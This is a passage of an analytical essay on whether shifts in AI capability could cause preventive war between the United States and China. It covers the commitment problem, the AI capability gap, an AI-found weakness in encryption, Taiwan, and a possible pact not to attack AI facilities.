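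The war in the first case is a waste for both states, and the rising state can expect only 0.4 from it. If the declining state believed a promise of 0.2 in the second period, waiting would be worth 1.2 to it, just enough to prevent the attack, and the rising state would keep 0.8. The rising state would willingly make that promise, but nothing would stop it from breaking its word and keeping the 0.2 when the time came.

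| Case | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning falls from 70% to 10% | 1.2 | 1.0 | War |
| Chance falls only to 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | Peace |
| Chance falls to 10%, with a believed promise of 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Peace, barely |
| Chance falls to 10%, but war costs 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |
| Chance falls to 50%, and the prize lasts ten more periods instead of one | 7.5 | 5.8 | War |

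In a security community, states believe that promise. Canada's chance of winning a war with the United States has been close to zero for a century, so by the logic of the first row it should have received almost nothing in its disputes with Washington. It has done much better because neither government decides fishing quotas or tariffs by asking how a war would go. Where both sides dependably expect not to fight, a shift in military power no longer changes what each can keep, so the side losing power has no reason to strike before the shift happens. Britain gambled on a similar expectation when it gave way to a rising United States in the 1890s.

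The model takes each government's aims as fixed, so it shows what such a belief is worth but not where it comes from.

### Whether AI could bring a decisive lead

The gravest shift would be what philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* sets out the usual argument for why AI might provide one. Large numbers of AI systems could take over most labour, including scientific research, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority. An intelligence recursion would widen the lead further. The paper also lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and describes it as most plausible when a country's rivals cannot credibly promise not to use such AI to dominate it. Sabotaging a rival's AI projects would be a smaller preventive act with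 the same motive.

There is now some evidence for the first stage of this process. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own model, Claude, rose from under 1% to 26%. At OpenAI, the AI agents working for an average researcher now do 5.7 working days of work per day, up from half a day. Chinese labs use AI agents too, but they have far fewer chips to run them on. If research increasingly depends on compute, the country with more compute should pull further ahead.

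Fearon himself doubts that this would end in domination. He argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI will not free any country from its vulnerability to nuclear attack. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to destroy or block nearly all of the rival's weapons at the first attempt, using a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. Even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

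If Fearon is right, the fourth row of the table applies, where a war would do a declining state too much harm for it to start one, however badly its position is about to deteriorate. That is reassuring about an all-out war between the United States and China, but less so about smaller attacks that each government might hope to keep below the nuclear threshold. The reassurance also depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a government could start a war because it feared the other was about to achieve a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible.

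The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. The two arguments fit Fearon's two causes of war. As Kreps says, a quick race would shorten the time in which rivals have to guess at each other's strength. But power would also shift over fewer years, giving both sides fewer chances to renegotiate than if the shift took twenty years. The example above suggests that this is the worse of the two problems.

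### The gap between American and Chinese AI

Even a large lead might not last if the other side can copy it. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind American ones in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American companies at the frontier against dozens of strong Chinese ones, which makes it hard for Washington to hold China back by restricting any single Chinese company.

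The latest figures, however, show the American lead over China growing. By 8 December, according to Huxiu, American companies held all top ten places on the AI capability index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months and attributes it partly to chip controls and the crackdown on distillation.

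Some of this apparent reversal comes from a change in the test. The index now gives 60% of its weight to questions that are not public and 55% to complex tasks in which a model works as an agent, and Chinese models do worse on both. Private questions are harder to prepare for than public ones, which suggests that some of the earlier, smaller gaps understated the American lead. But the change in the test probably does not explain the whole reversal, because the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

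tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask something more useful for a bargain, namely what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the abilities China develops with its own chips, data and researchers from those it derives from the United States through smuggled compute, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. A Chinese lab that depends on the second kind would slow down when its source did.

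*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that Beijing answered the American accusations by attributing China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". If that progress instead depends on distilling American models, as Washington's position implies, the United States could slow its own labs at less risk than it supposes. American restraint would be more dangerous for the United States if Beijing is right, so Beijing's claim weakens the case of Chinese diplomats who want that restraint.

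Public tests cannot show who is ahead in the systems that matter most, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A Chinese analyst who wants to know how far behind China is would have to guess at the abilities of models that only the companies and a few American officials have seen. Each government can therefore see itself as the declining state, Beijing because of the December index and Washington because of how quickly the gap closed between January and October.

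### A secret advantage in breaking codes

In December 2026 the public learned that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery came close to the sudden, secret advantage rivals fear, because a country that could fully exploit such weaknesses might read its rival's messages, forge its digital signatures and get into its networks.

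AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) relays a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the discovery concerns elliptic curve cryptography, a method that secures much web traffic and the signatures behind cryptocurrencies. According to that report, Anthropic made the finding in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. VandeHei describes earlier private conversations, beginning in the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

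What is public about who heard, and how, is fairly clear up to a point:

- The companies told the US government, promptly by their own account. They consulted it about what to disclose and when.
- Washington told Britain. Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre said that his agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports. He called it new and valid, but no immediate threat.
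- Someone told Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic. Its chief executive said that it had received a briefing, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026), but not from whom.
- The public heard on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. It did not name the affected methods.

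As of 8 December, there was no public report that Washington had told Beijing anything before that announcement. The planned channel for AI incidents may not have been working, and it is unclear whether a laboratory discovery would count as an incident. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work. He also reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it, which gave officials a reason to stay silent. A pause could in principle have reassured Beijing, but only if Beijing knew about it.

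Britain therefore seems to have learned of the discovery from an intelligence partner, while China probably had to rely on press releases and whatever its spies could find. This difference illustrates the value of being in a security community with the country that leads in AI.

The warning did help China a little. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers (Anthropic, 2026). Those standards are public, so Chinese banks could adopt them too. But American companies and the US government still hold the method of attack, and Beijing cannot know whether the NSA used the intervening weeks or months to read Chinese traffic. The NSA has warned that adversaries already store encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and Chinese officials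 will assume that it does the same.

The episode offers evidence both for and against the theory. The leap came suddenly, and the people involved kept it secret for at least several weeks, but a competitor apparently reproduced it in about a month. That competitor was American, however, and had chips that no Chinese lab can match. The best evidence on Chinese followers comes from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), which reports that Chinese models helped researchers find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese encryption standards. Those were experimental designs, many of them presumably far weaker than the systems that protect the internet. This shows that Chinese AI can do this kind of work, but not how long it would take to repeat the American result.

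Slow adoption of new technology can help an attacker, because a breakthrough in breaking encryption can take effect in weeks, while replacing the vulnerable software and hardware takes years. People who doubt that AI will bring a decisive lead often argue that slow adoption also keeps the leader from exploiting an advantage before others catch up. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that an order President Trump signed in June gives American agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with earlier deadlines for the most valuable systems. According to AsiaOne, China published 119 proposals for its own new standards only in September and was still testing them. If it waits for those standards instead of using the American ones, it may stay exposed for longer than the United States.

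None of this amounted to domination, since a country can lose some of its secrets and still have its nuclear submarines. But the discovery was a by-product of testing, and in November nobody outside a small group could have known whether the American government had gained a minor advantage or a very large one.

### Preparing for war over Taiwan

Even a lead in AI far too small for world domination could change who would win a war over Taiwan. American and Chinese forces prepare more seriously to fight each other over Taiwan than over any other dispute. The People's Republic claims the island as part of China but has never governed it. Taiwan has some 23 million people and an elected government. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, or if Beijing decides that possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted. Xi Jinping told the Communist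 Party's congress in October 2022 that China would never promise to renounce the use of force.

The American position is deliberately less clear. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons and to keep the capacity to resist an attack on it, but does not commit it to fight. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend the island, and each time his officials said that policy had not changed. Donald Trump has generally declined to say whether they would. His National Security Strategy of December 2025 called deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority, "ideally by preserving military overmatch", and promised forces able to stop aggression anywhere along the chain of islands from Japan to the Philippines.

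Chinese and American military planning goes well beyond Canada's and Denmark's worst-case studies of an American attack. The CIA's director, William Burns, said in 2023 that Xi had told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, which does not mean he had decided to invade. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on the Chinese military, China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. A few days later, soon after Washington had announced about $11 billion in arms sales to Taipei, Chinese forces practised blockading the island's ports in a live-fire exercise. By Shore's measure of visible military preparations, the United States and China are a long way from a security community.

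American and Chinese military plans both include AI. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" of drones that would hold up an invasion for a month while other forces arrived. Through its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, the Pentagon aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's greater numbers of ships and missiles, but it missed that goal. In Chinese doctrine, the next stage of war is "intelligentised", meaning that AI would help to find targets, direct swarms of drones and speed up commanders' decisions. China displayed new uncrewed aircraft and submarines at its military parade in September 2025.

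The commitment problem may be worse over Taiwan than in a contest for world domination. Fearon's nuclear argument holds best when a country's survival is at stake. In a war over Taiwan, leaders on either side might hope that nobody would use nuclear weapons and so expect a less destructive war, which would move the calculation back towards the first row of the table. A smaller shift in power could also be enough to create the problem. If Beijing believed that American drones would make an invasion hopeless after 2029, it would have a reason to act earlier. If Washington thought that Chinese drone factories were about to make the island indefensible, it would hurry to arm Taiwan, and Beijing could see that as the start of a permanent separation.

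For half a century both governments have managed the dispute by putting it off. Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger in 1973 that China could do without Taiwan for the time being and "let it come after one hundred years". Postponement suits both governments as long as neither expects to be in a much worse position later. Kupchan recommends leaving the hardest dispute until last, and no better approach to Taiwan is available, but waiting looks riskier when a technology might change the military balance within a few years. Xi has also said that the problem cannot be handed down from generation to generation.

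Personal assurances do not solve this. Trump said in August 2025 that Xi had told him China would not invade Taiwan while Trump was president. Even if Xi said so and meant it, the promise would lapse when Trump left office, so military planners in Washington and Taipei still have to prepare for a possible invasion after that.

Territorial compromise is also difficult because, as Fearon noted, some things states bargain over are themselves sources of power, so a state that gives up part of one now is weaker in the next round. Taiwan is such a source of power because of its location and its chip plants. Any settlement that gave Beijing a say over the plants would also affect the balance of power in AI, and Washington would have to trust China not to use the gain to demand more.

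### A community limited to AI

The United States and China are unlikely to give up their plans for Taiwan soon, but they might renounce force over AI alone. Neither would bomb, sabotage or disable the other's data centres, laboratories or chip factories to stop its AI progress, while both would keep the forces they have for a war over Taiwan.

Two rivals, India and Pakistan, made a similar bargain in December 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. They fought near Kargil in 1999 and struck each other with missiles and drones in May 2025, yet they exchanged the lists again on 1 January 2026. A similar pact on AI could list the largest civilian data centres. It would rule out the sabotage threatened under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and come close to the promise Mazarr proposes.

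Such an arrangement could also arguably be called the beginning of a community. If American and Chinese officials really stopped thinking of each other's AI laboratories as targets, they would have stopped treating one subject as a security issue, much as Wæver described in Western Europe. That would give each side a reason to think they might be able to do the same with another subject.

Deutsch's definition rules out a security community between the United States and China that covers data centres but not Taiwan, because the expectation of peace has to cover the whole relationship. India and Pakistan's pact not to attack each other's nuclear facilities has lasted for more than thirty years, but both countries still prepare to fight each other. The pact is a security regime, in Jervis's sense, that covers one kind of target.

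A peace limited to AI would be valuable even if it did not meet the definition of a security community. The more serious objection is that AI cannot easily be separated from the dispute over Taiwan. Unlike a nuclear power station, a data centre might help an army cross the strait, by planning its logistics or controlling its drones. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Chinese military procurement notices have mentioned DeepSeek's models. The promise to spare data centres would matter most during a war, but it would also be weakest then, because each side would have strong reasons to attack the computers that were helping the other to win.

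Such a deal would also be hard to keep before a war. Each government would promise not to interfere with its rival's AI, while the rival remained free to use that AI against it in a conflict over Taiwan. In the terms of the example, the declining state would give up its chance to stop the shift in power and get no assurance about what the other state would do afterwards. A government that expected the next generation of models to decide a battle in the strait would honour the deal only if it strongly trusted its rival or seriously doubted that its own sabotage would work.

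In the collection with Kreps, Vaynman and Volpe propose a partial remedy, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would enforce visible differences between military and civilian AI, such as separate hardware or watermarks that outsiders can check. If this worked, a pact could protect civilian systems and leave military ones as legitimate targets. But each side would still need to believe that the other could not quickly move a civilian model onto a military machine, and copying a model takes very little time.

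Spying would still cause friction, though Deutsch's definition does not forbid it and allies spy on each other. In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that Chinese AI, chip and biotechnology firms were legitimate targets for espionage. China's commerce ministry spoke of "bandit logic" in response and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). The practical difficulty for an AI pact is that an agent or implant that can copy a laboratory's work can often damage it too, so a company that found one could not tell whether its owner was keeping the promise.

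The two powers could instead try to settle Taiwan first. If the United States announced that it would not fight for the island, they would lose their main reason to plan a war with each other, and Deutsch's test would not cover a Chinese attack on Taiwan because it applies only to relations between members. But China could then use force against 23 million people who had relied on American support, and Japan and the Philippines would have to question their own alliances with the United States. Washington would also have strengthened China without knowing what it would do next. If Beijing instead renounced force, it would have to amend its own law and accept that Taiwan might never choose unification, which no Chinese leader has been willing to do.

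Argentina and Brazil extended their peace from one subject to others, but they had no territorial dispute left by the time they opened their nuclear sites. A pact on AI facilities between Washington and Beijing would have to survive alongside an active dispute over Taiwan, for which both are buying weapons. India and Pakistan have kept a pact against attacking each other's nuclear facilities for decades despite their own dispute, but either would gain very little from such an attack.
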